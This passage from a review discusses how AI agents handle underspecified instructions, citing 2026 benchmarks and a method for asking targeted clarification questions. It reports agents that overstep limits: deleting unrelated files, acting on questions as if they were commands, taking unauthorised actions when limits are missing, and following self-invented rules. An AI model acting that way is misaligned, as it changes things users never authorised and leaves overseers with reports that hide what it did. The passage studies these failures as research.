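Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested what happens when each kind of information is unclear or absent. They ran five models on 48 tasks, each with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context). They always judged the work by the complete specification:

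| Instruction | Completed the task | Obeyed the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average across cases of ambiguous and missing information, gaps in the goal lowered completion by 57.2 points. Gaps in the limits lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0 points.

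For a designer who relies on reports, a missing limit is more dangerous than a missing goal. An agent without the goal usually leaves the task unfinished and may stop to ask, but an agent without a limit can finish the task and truthfully report that it has done so, and the result may not show what it did along the way. The agents had tools that broke the rules and an instruction that no longer mentioned those rules, so the 4.7 per cent isn't evidence of carelessness.

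Huang and colleagues also estimated how often agents would succeed if every agent that asked a question had received the complete information. The success rate would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the limits were missing. Agents rarely ask about missing limits, probably because they can carry on without knowing them.

### Should the agent infer, obey or ask?

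Liu and colleagues argue that agents should infer unstated requirements, because users can't state a requirement they don't know about, and an agent that waits for a complaint corrects itself only after the damage is done. The opposing view is that the agent should follow the instruction as given or ask for clarification, because a wrong inference replaces the designer's goal with the agent's guess.

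Their own audit provides some evidence for this worry, since the most common failure was an agent following a rule of its own. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) also finds that coding agents infer some things much better than others. They were most reliable about the intent and scope of a request, but Claude Code picked up only 54.2 per cent of the expected points about code structure. Codex picked up 42.0 per cent of those points and 41.9 per cent of the points about what the data meant.

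Agents can also infer tasks that nobody set. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested models in conversations where the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Some models treated a question as an instruction to change something, and Kimi K3 did so about twice as often as the next model. In TiGanEval, Kimi K3 was also much better at meeting unstated requirements than GPT-5.6 Terra, the only other model in both studies. A readiness to go beyond instructions may explain both results, but two models are far too few to establish that.

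*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that went beyond what a harmless request required, for example by deleting unrelated files. When the researchers removed the statement of what the agent was authorised to do, the rate of such actions rose by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on the model. In *SNARE* (2026), 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions. The researchers designed these tasks to provoke such actions, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

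These findings suggest that it is usually safer for an agent to infer an extra limit than an extra outcome. An agent that wrongly infers a limit leaves something undone, which the designer can usually notice and correct, whereas one that wrongly infers an outcome changes things that nobody authorised it to touch. There are exceptions, such as a robot that protects the vase while injured people wait for the equipment. The findings don't support literal obedience either, since an agent that obeys literally charges customers twice.

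An agent can avoid guessing by asking the user, provided that it notices the gap and the user knows the answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to vague requests into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed the gap. Training can make agents better at noticing. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95 per cent of all instructions, vague and clear.

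In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent has to finish questioning a simulated client before it builds anything, and the client answers from the complete requirements. The simulated user in TiGanEval doesn't have the complete requirements and must reply "I do not know" to questions they can't answer. Benchmarks like SWE-Clar favour agents that ask questions, while benchmarks like TiGanEval favour agents that infer the requirements, so neither kind can show which approach is better in general.

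### Asking only when the plan would miss something

Tulli and colleagues (AAAI 2026) combine inference with a few well-chosen questions. Their method starts from the idea that people sometimes leave things out because they consider them inevitable. A bottleneck is a state that every path to the goal passes through. An implicit sub-goal is a bottleneck in the user's picture of the world that the user also wants the robot to reach. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, so they think any route will pass through the city centre and don't mention it.

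The payment example has a similar explanation. A user who believes that a timed-out payment never goes through will think that each customer pays only once, no matter how often the system retries.

The robot has its own model of the world and a set of models that the user might have. It proceeds as follows:

1. Find the bottlenecks in each possible user model. These are the candidates for implicit sub-goals.
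2. Work out which candidates it can reach together on the way to the goal.
3. If it can reach them all, do so without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask first about candidates that it can't reach at all. Then choose questions that keep the expected number of questions as low as possible.
5. Stop asking as soon as one plan covers everything the user might still want, or as soon as it is clear that no plan can.

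Suppose the tourist might care about a bridge, the city centre and an old gate, and roadworks have closed the bridge. If the robot can reach the other two on one route, it asks only about the bridge. It takes that route if the tourist doesn't care about the bridge, and otherwise reports that no suitable route exists. The tourist may have to make a detour to a gate that doesn't interest them, because the method prioritises asking fewer questions over finding a shorter route.

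Tulli and colleagues compared the method with a robot that asks about every bottleneck, using four simulated grid worlds. On 4-by-4 grids, the method needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, while the other robot needed 3.7 to 4.8. On 8-by-8 grids, the method needed 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the worlds, but it saved no questions in the fourth. The larger grids took more than five minutes of computing, which is slow for a map of 64 squares.

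In a user study, 54 people watched two robots and chose which one they would buy. One robot asked about everything, which took 22 questions for a tour guide and five for an office assistant. The other asked a single targeted question and received 68.5 per cent of the choices. Among the people who saw the office robots, the preference was weak enough that it could have been chance. The study shows that people prefer fewer questions, but it doesn't test whether the robot can find out what they really want.

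The method guarantees a limited form of adequacy. If the robot finds a suitable plan, every run that reaches the goal also passes through all the implicit sub-goals. The proof assumes that the robot's own model is right, that the user's model is among those it considers, and that the user answers truthfully and correctly. The last assumption may not hold. Participants in the study chose the answers that fitted the best way of doing the task only 68.1 per cent of the time, although those who chose other answers weren't necessarily wrong about what they wanted. The method also identifies only states that the robot should reach, so it wouldn't protect the vase.

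An agent can also make a question easier to answer by finding out the facts first. The user with the checkout may not know that timed-out payments often go through, but an agent that has read the logs can explain that a retry would charge some customers twice and ask whether that is acceptable before it changes anything.
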